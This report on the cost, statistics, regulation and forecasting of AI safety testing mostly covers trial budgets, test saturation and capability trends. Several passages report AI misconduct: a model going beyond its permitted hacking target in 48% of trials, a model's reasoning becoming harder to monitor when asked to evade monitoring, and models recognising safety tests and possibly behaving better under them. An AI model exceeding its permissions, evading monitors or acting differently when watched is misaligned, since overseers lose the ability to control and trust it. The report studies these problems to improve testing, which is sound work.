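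Judging 1.2 million answers at a minute each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Automated judges are much faster, but they disagree with human experts more in some languages than in others.

### What the trials cost

Anthropic charges a flat $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $9 and the 3,000 trials in one cell cost $27,000 in input alone. OpenAI has the same base price for Astra, but its surcharge on prompts above 272,000 tokens doubles the cost of the cell to $54,000. The table uses four example prompt lengths, each with 100 cells (ten languages times ten behaviors).

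| Prompt length (tokens) | One cell, flat price | 100 cells, flat price | One cell, Astra | 100 cells, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $60 | $6,000 | $60 | $6,000 |
| 20,000 | $600 | $60,000 | $600 | $60,000 |
| 200,000 | $6,000 | $600,000 | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| 900,000 | $27,000 | $2,700,000 | $54,000 | $5,400,000 |
| All four | | $3,366,000 | | $6,066,000 |

The longest prompts account for 89% of the Astra total. OpenAI, which pays its own computing costs rather than list prices, can afford six million dollars, but most university groups cannot. Prices do fall, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor.

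OpenAI also limits how many tokens a customer can send each minute. For Astra, the limit is a million on the second-lowest paid tier and 40 million on the highest. Sending the 270 billion tokens in the 100 longest cells would take 188 days at the lower limit and just under five days at the higher one. OpenAI's median interval between flagships in 2026 was 74 days, so a small outside team without special access could see two successors come out before it finished.

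### How to manage with less

The easiest way to save money is to batch requests that don't need immediate answers, because both companies process batches at half price.

Caching saves more, as long as many trials begin with the same long text and differ only in the final request. The table shows how caching changes the cost of one cell at 900,000 tokens, leaving out the short final requests and the answers.

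| Design of the 3,000 trials | Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different texts | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| 3,000 different texts, in batches | $27,000 | $13,500 |
| 100 texts with 30 requests each, cached | $7,470 | $1,778 |
| One text with 3,000 requests, cached | $5,421 | $686 |

The cheapest design has a serious weakness, because 3,000 requests about one document show how the model behaves with that document. It might be unusually easy. Using 100 documents is a sensible compromise, but the 30 trials that share a document tend to have similar results and so count for less than 30 independent ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

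effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per document and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same document. With n = 3,000, m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the test is equivalent to about 770 independent trials. If none of them fails, the limit is roughly 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 1,000.

A tester could also spread a small number of trials over all the cells. Eight trials in each of the 400 cells make 3,200, which would cost about $16,000 on Astra. If none fails, the average failure rate across the cells is probably below 1 in 1,000. But the tester could easily miss a single bad cell. If the model failed 10% of the time in one cell, there would be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of seeing no failures in its eight trials. Another option is to run 300 trials in every cell, enough to show that a cell's failure rate is probably below about 1% if none fails, and save the full 3,000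 for cells that show failures or involve the worst harms.

Statistical pooling uses results from one cell to improve the estimates for others. A simple version assumes that each language, behavior and length has its own effect and that these effects add up:

log-odds of failure = baseline + language effect + behavior effect + length effect

This takes 22 numbers (1 + 9 + 9 + 3) instead of 400 separate rates, so each estimate draws on far more trials. The item-response method that Zhang and colleagues used for refusals in ten languages is similar. However, a formula that only adds separate effects will underestimate a problem specific to one combination, such as when a model handles self-harm well in Swahili and in long chats but badly in long Swahili chats. The formula Zhang and colleagues used has a term for such exceptions, but each exception still needs enough trials of its own to be detected.

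### How far evidence carries over to a new version

A team testing a new version already has results for the old one. It can give each old trial partial credit:

effective trials = new trials + a × old trials

The fraction a is the share of the old trials that still counts as evidence about the new version. It is zero if the old results are irrelevant and one if the two versions behave identically. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 trials. With a = 0.5, 1,500 clean trials on the new version give the same assurance as 3,000 would without the old results. With a = 0.9, 300 are enough. Nobody knows a before testing the new version, and it can differ from one behavior to another.

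It may be more realistic to assume that an update leaves most behaviors alone and badly damages a few. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the update has damaged a certain behavior, which now fails in 1% of trials, and that an undamaged behavior almost never fails. After 300 clean trials on the new version, the chance of damage falls to

(0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

This is the best argument for regression tests, which repeat the same tests on each new version to check whether anything has got worse. A few hundred trials per cell can detect serious damage at a tenth of the cost of testing from scratch. Slow deterioration is harder to catch. A team needs about 3,800 trials on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%. Several small rises in a row could go unnoticed, so it helps to compare the newest version with one from a year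 ago as well as with its predecessor.

Regression tests only check for problems that somebody has already thought to test for. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Sol's result is alarming because the model was already in public use, and rerunning the older tests could not have revealed the problem. Astra's result is a large improvement, though how low a failure rate it implies depends on the number of trials.

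### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this reckless.

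*Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, published by The Decoder, describes complaints about more than time. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialized data) to see how much they could help with misuse such as making biological weapons, but the newspaper found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, unfinished versions that it later developed further, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

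OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the balance between speed and thoroughness was good. These replies are reasonable but incomplete. GPT-4 was also a bigger leap than o3, and its testers had fewer ready-made tests to reuse. But automation doesn't explain why the newest models weren't given fine-tuning tests. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and a small difference could change the result of a test near its pass mark. All these articles rely on one newspaper report with anonymous sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence about one company in early 2025.

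Developers didn't always publish their results on time, either. That spring, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its equivalent of a system card, weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Practice in 2026 looks better in some respects. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day, and its announcement included results from ARC Prize, an outside tester that must have had early access. NewsBricks reported that the US government's voluntary pre-release check of Gemini 4 Argon was still under way when Google gave the model to its first outside users. None of this shows how many days the testers had, which is the question the Financial Times raised.

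The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, gives one benchmark for a reasonable amount of testing time. Its chapter on the most advanced models, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. The chapter also requires developers to give qualified outside evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases.

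Even that schedule is slow compared with the pace of releases. An outside team that starts on launch day, tests for 20 business days and then waits another 30 business days will publish 70 days after launch. That equals Anthropic's median interval between flagships in 2026 and is four days shorter than OpenAI's. The findings would still help people who use the old model and serve as a baseline for the new one, but they would come too late to influence the original release. Access before launch is therefore much more useful to an outside tester than the same number of days after it.

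### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the EU Code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The grounds include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for example after further training or with new tools or more computing time per answer. A serious incident or the discovery that the original tests were inaccurate can also count. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

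These rules apply to new models and to updates that keep a model's existing name. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to retune it for everyday conversation. Under the Code, OpenAI would make the initial judgment about whether this materially changed the model's behavior in a way that affected a serious risk, and would have to justify its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

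The Code allows evidence to carry over. A developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and between full assessments it can run lighter automated tests. It can also skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions in comparison with one that has already passed:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
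- It scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A cheaper model in the same family could easily meet these conditions. A new flagship usually won't, because developers intend flagships to score higher. The exemption is therefore narrower than the common argument that a small step needs little testing would suggest.

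Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. At the current pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would usually replace a flagship long before the update was due.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the chapter covers large-scale risks, and it requires every developer to assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not specify languages or input lengths. A developer could therefore follow it carefully and still know little about how its model responds in Amharic to a suicidal teenager.

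California's law, SB 53, focuses on disclosure. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The duty took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the National Law Review explains. A capable model trained more efficiently could fall below that threshold.

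The report must list the languages the model supports, according to another law firm, ZwillGen. This creates a public record for each major version, but it doesn't show that the model is safe in any of those languages. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework covers the criteria for updating it, so companies have considerable say over what prompts a review. Much also depends on the word "substantially", because weekly changes to settings would probably not qualify individually, even if together they changed the model a good deal.

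### How quickly a test stops being useful

A test can now go from very hard to saturated within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that ten members of the public attempted each game, and a game was included only if at least two of them completed it on their first encounter. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people.

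When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, and its creators believed it was the only general test of AI agents that models had not yet saturated. The blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both still scored below 1% a few weeks after their release. By early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. The November scores in the table are ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

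| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and uses compaction when the history becomes long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard setup had understated Sol's ability. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard conditions make comparisons fair. Both are right, because the setups measure different things. For safety testers, the result from the setup that users have is more relevant,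 since a test in the standard setup could have put a dangerous ability at a third of its real level.

However, testing every setup is expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra at six reasoning levels in both setups cost about $359,000 in total, and they covered only one model on one test, with no variation in language.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. A low score can reassure a developer that a model can't yet do something harmful, but once models score 100%, the test can't show how much further their abilities go. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then made a new version from flaws that had come to light in the previous three months, partly because the models might have seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, about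 seven times Sol's 5.5%, although the two models had looked fairly close on the old one.

Fresh questions also make it harder to prepare a model for a specific test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build software that would help models play a few of its public games, then tried the software on others. With one of these systems, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Safeguards that a developer tunes against a known list of harmful prompts could likewise work on that list but fail on other prompts. Keeping some prompts private helps, but replacing them takes time and, in low-resource languages, speakers who are already hard to find.

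### Staged release and monitoring

Any test, however large, will miss some rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, a test of 3,000 trials has a 97% chance of missing it. The model has a 95% chance of doing it at least once in 300,000 real requests, and a popular app gets that many very quickly. Releasing a model to a small group first can therefore expose problems before most people have access.

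How well a staged release works depends on who gets early access and how long the early stage lasts. Astra's limited stage lasted one day, which is hardly enough time to find and fix a subtle problem, and Argon's lasted 13. Argon's first users were cybersecurity specialists, who are well placed to find hacking risks but unlikely to hold long emotional conversations with it or write to it in Yoruba. A staged release would find more of the problems that ordinary tests miss if an early stage included volunteers who speak low-resource languages and people who keep the same chat going for weeks.

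Monitoring after release has caught problems that led OpenAI to quickly withdraw a sycophantic GPT-4o update and an o4-mini snapshot. The public was already using both models, so monitoring limited the harm but didn't prevent it. Monitoring also detects a sudden rise in flagged content more easily than a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, which may never trigger an alarm or a complaint.

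With Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions while it works and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorized. This goes further than checking afterward, but it sometimes interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI also acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, but a later model may be able to hide it.

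Monitoring can miss the same failures as the tests it backs up. If a classifier is less accurate in Hausa, it will flag fewer of the failures there, and the low count will look like a low failure rate. A developer can check for this by having Hausa speakers review a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to it, including conversations the classifier did not flag. If 3,000 of those contain no harmful answers, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to what Hausa speakers actually ask, which translated test prompts may not represent.

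## Forecasting the next generation from these trends

From releases up to June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows were growing about 30-fold a year. Leading models then accepted about a million tokens. Another 18 months at the same rate would have given, by December 2026,

1 million × 30^1.5 ≈ 164 million tokens

Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from tenfold to 50-fold growth a year. Tenfold growth gives a forecast of 32 million tokens, and 50-fold growth gives 354 million. Flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept about one million, so even the lowest forecast was about 32 times the actual figure.

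Epoch AI had published a growth rate but had not made this forecast. In a later essay, though, it argued that very long contexts could let models learn on the job, and that this might happen "very soon" if windows kept growing at even a fraction of the earlier pace. The essay supported the need for longer windows with the example of an agent that records its work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, which fills a million tokens in 33 minutes and ten million in about five and a half hours. It was reasonable to assume demand for windows of more than a million tokens, but windows stopped growing despite it.

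### Why the 30-fold forecast missed

The forecast extrapolated 18 months ahead from 25 months of data, and a few unusual models had a large effect on the slope. Without Llama 4 Scout, the record context window grew about eightfold a year, and the forecast for today would still have been 23 million tokens.

The 90% interval didn't help because it accounts only for which models were sampled, not for the chance that growth would stop.

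Pooling the developers also hid that each company's context window tends to stay the same size for a long time and then jump. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic reached 200,000 tokens with Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and was still there with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A straight line through every company's models makes a few jumps by different companies look like steady growth.

The size of the context window a company releases depends partly on cost. According to the Epoch AI essay, Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it cost too much to run. A forecast based only on what Google could build would have overestimated the window it released. Search, notes and compaction then gave developers cheaper ways to work with long material.

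A forecaster who had assumed no change at all after June 2025 would have been almost exactly right.

Usable context kept growing. On the eight-needle retrieval test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI's leader in June 2025, scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Fifteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. That is growth of 28- to 48-fold a year, depending on which end of that range counts as Astra's usable context. Usable context, rather than the advertised window, therefore grew about 30-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different companies and had different reasoning settings.

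Much of the gain also came suddenly. OpenAI's score near a million tokens rose from 36.6% in March 2026 to 96.3% by September, which a forecaster looking only at OpenAI would probably not have predicted. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, at 76% to 78%, were the best hint that such a high score was possible.

### Eight curves and four measures of capability

Trends in general ability have been easier to forecast than window sizes, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures:

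- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the time horizon of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which is the length of programming task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

In the formulas below, y is the capability score and t is time in years. For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the task length.

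| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | One change of rate, at a date the data determine |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
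| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted models they hadn't seen. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff, such as June 2024 for the Capabilities Index, and compared the curve's predictions with the later results. Then it added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. This is expanding-window validation, and it puts each curve in the position of a forecaster who doesn't know the future. The error is

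error = √(average of (prediction − result)²)

Epoch AI measured this over several periods, mainly six months ahead. At their current pace, OpenAI and Anthropic each release two or three flagship models in that time.

The reasoning split had the smallest error on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. This uncertainty has little effect on a forecast six months ahead, but over three years a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines can give very different predictions.

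WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. Epoch AI might also have missed a real change, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. They don't show that tone in Yoruba or judgment in a conversation about suicide has improved at the same rate.

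The same validation would have exposed the problem with context windows early. The record grew at a rate of about 78-fold a year between June 2023, when GPT-4 had a 32,000-token window, and May 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro reached two million. Another year at that rate would have produced a window of more than 150 million tokens. By May 2025, the record was Scout's ten million, and no other model exceeded two million.

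### Keeping frequent releases from looking like faster progress

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, and the company releases it every six months. The public model is six points behind just before each release and three points behind on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. Anyone who tracks the best public model day by day will then see an extra gain of two and a half points, although research has not sped up.

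Epoch AI removed this effect by drawing a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, and reading a value off the line for each day. In the example, the line rises one point a month both before and after the switch. Epoch AI also calculated forecast errors on daily values, so a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one. It reached the same overall conclusions when it repeated the analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Faster releases therefore don't explain the acceleration.

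The scale of the index is harder to correct for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Capabilities Index grew 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that the two results may share a measurement flaw instead of confirming each other. On such scales, a model whose chance of beating another rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% gains one unit each time, but the second unit may not represent as much extra ability as the first. This weakens claims that progress is exactly twice as fast, but is less of a problem for forecasting the next score on the same index.

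A measure can also become too imprecise to forecast. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. That range is consistent with either a sharp acceleration or a slowdown.

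Results at work may lag behind all these curves because real tasks are messier than tests that a program can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the curves with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real work tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

In November 2026, METR reported from an investigation at Anthropic that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to three times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that the data from public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Forecasters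 who see only deployed models get that information months later.

### A trend that broke upward

Context windows stopped growing when the trend said they would soar. Pretraining loss did the opposite. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual token)

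N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this measure for models going back to GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's own code as the test text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing major mathematical results. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

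At the old rate, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 over the nine months to November. It actually fell by about 0.12, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts of the 2026 models based on the earlier trend would have been too cautious.

The break may not last. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so only a few can come after the break. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this, since it mostly credits long-term investments in research and computing, and AI assistance to a lesser extent. OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,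 relays a concern that the figures may not allow for it.

OpenAI's next disclosures should help to decide between these explanations. In six months, the loss would fall from 0.76 to about 0.75 at the old rate, or to about 0.68 at the new rate. If the backlog explanation is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements.

Even a correct forecast of loss leaves much of a consumer model's ability unexplained, because loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses this weakness and shares Anthropic's own loss curve. The figures below come from Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, as given in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI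 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

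OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, it would reach that range five or six months after the model with a loss of 0.76. It admits that it doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them yet, which is a serious gap in safety planning.

### Predicting a model's scores from simpler tests

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to forecast specific abilities without training any new models. The method uses published scores for about 100 models from many developers. It assumes that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between them. With a single underlying ability S, a simplified version is

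S = k × log(training compute) + c

score on a hard task = σ(w × S + d)

The values of k and c differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same computation, but the second formula is the same for all families. As in the item-response formula, σ turns a number into a probability.

Suppose that w is 1 and d is 0, and that three small models have S values of −4, −3 and −2, based on simple tests. They score 2%, 5% and 12% on the hard task. If a new model's S is 1, the formula predicts a score of 73%. The new model is further along the same curve, but someone who looked only at the hard task might call this a sudden leap. Ruan used this approach to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, from their scores on simpler tests.

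This method suits consumer models well because outsiders can measure S from simple tests even when a developer doesn't disclose how much computing power it used. A safety team could use it to decide which expensive tests to run first on a new model. But the method assumes that abilities keep rising together. Claude Opus 4.7 improved at programming but got much worse at eight-needle retrieval, so a forecast based on its programming score would have wrongly predicted better retrieval. The method also can't predict safeguards, which differ between Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 although their abilities are the same.

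### Estimating rare failures from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the rare failures that small tests miss. They estimated the probability that each prompt produces the harmful answer, rather than only recording whether the model failed once. This probability is often tiny but rarely zero. They then looked at how quickly it rises among the worst prompts.

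For each prompt, they calculated a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for the most dangerous prompts

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Rearranging the formula gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p = e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

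With p written as 10^−z, the method assumes that z shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and z falls by a quarter between them, from 6 to 4.5. Each later row reduces z by another quarter.

| Number of prompts | z | Chance that the worst prompt produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
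| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.50 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.38 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 2.53 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1 in 79 |

If testers had sampled one answer per prompt, the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no failures. According to the forecast, however, a million prompts are likely to include at least one that is fairly dangerous.

Many weak prompts can also add up. With one answer to each prompt, the chance of at least one failure is

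1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some misses were very large. Since the errors were small in absolute terms, the biggest misses probably involved very small probabilities. Underestimating risk is worse for a safety team than overestimating it, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

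Most of these experiments measured the chance of one harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which takes little compute but is narrower than the chance of any harmful answer. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for the keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

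Deployments in the study had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which assumes the pattern continues well beyond the tested range. The study also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. A developer could come closer to meeting that assumption by collecting prompts from an early release in each major language and fitting a separate curve for each, but outside testers would need to pay for repeated sampling.

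Forecasts based on tests assume that a model will behave the same way after testing, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a safety test, real failures will be more common than forecast. Prompts from real conversations partly address this problem because they contain fewer of these clues.

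### A procedure for the next release

The record of these trends suggests a cautious way to forecast a deployed model:

1. Use one developer's own releases, and keep the app separate from the developer interface.
2. Start from no change, then look for a specific reason to expect one, such as a lower price or a preview.
3. Hide the last year of data and check whether the method would have predicted it.
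4. Take the range from past outcomes, not from the uncertainty in a fitted slope.
5. Write down in advance what result would prove the forecast wrong.

This method is easiest to apply to the release date. If a developer's next release interval comes from the same process as the last eight, each of the nine is equally likely to be the longest or the shortest. The next interval therefore has a 1/9 chance of being the longest and a 1/9 chance of being the shortest, which leaves a 7/9 chance, or 78%, that it falls between the shortest and longest of the past eight. For n past intervals, the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

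The table applies this to the flagship releases listed earlier. Its date for Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026, comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Developer | Last flagship | Last eight intervals | Median | 78% range for the next flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 17, 2026 | 29 to 113 days | 75.5 days | December 16, 2026, to March 10, 2027 |
| Anthropic | November 9, 2026 | 12 to 111 days | 71.5 days | November 21, 2026, to February 28, 2027 |
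| Google | October 13, 2026 | 48 to 267 days | 153 days | November 30, 2026, to July 7, 2027 |

The medians put the next generation's release in late January or early February for OpenAI, around January 20 for Anthropic and in mid-March for Google. The earliest dates for Anthropic and Google had passed by early December, so later dates are now more likely. Google's range is too wide to be much use for planning.

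There is also reason to expect Anthropic's release pace to change. According to Tech Trenches, the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and is holding back some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. gw writes that outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Reinforcement learning and safety tests follow, so a flagship built on the new base model is unlikely before mid-2027. Another version of Fable 5 could still arrive within the range in the table. If no new Anthropic flagship appears by the end of February, the company has probably slowed down, and forecasters should stop using the 2026 intervals.

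For the other quantities, the past record supports these forecasts:

| Quantity | Forecast | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Window in the developer interface, next flagship | About 1 million tokens | A standard window of 2 million or more, or of 500,000 or less |
| Window in the app, over the next year | Unchanged to five times as large | A cut on a major plan, or a larger increase |
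| OpenAI's eight-needle score near 1 million tokens, next flagship | 90% to 100% | A score below 90% in the same setup |
| Number of languages a developer lists, next generation | Unchanged to 50% more | A list that doubles, or shrinks |
| Yoruba score of the next Claude Haiku, relative to English | 88% to 96% | A score outside the range on the same test |
| Extra harmful answers outside English, next flagship | 0 to 30 percentage points | A larger difference on the same kind of test |

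The first forecast is for the next flagship model, and a fair estimate is that it has about a 14% chance of a context window longer than 1.05 million tokens. None of the five 2026 models in the earlier table of context windows exceeds that length. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first exception after n cases without one at 1/(n + 2), which is 1/7 here. There would be reason to raise the estimate if OpenAI dropped its surcharge above 272,000 tokens or if cache prices fell sharply.

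Context windows in apps need a wider forecast range because they are still growing. Since 2025, the increases have varied from about 70% for quick answers on ChatGPT Plus to fivefold on Claude's paid plans. OpenAI's next flagship has perhaps a one-in-five chance of scoring below 90% on retrieval. OpenAI's scores have only risen so far, but a new version can score much lower than its predecessor, as Claude Opus 4.7 did.

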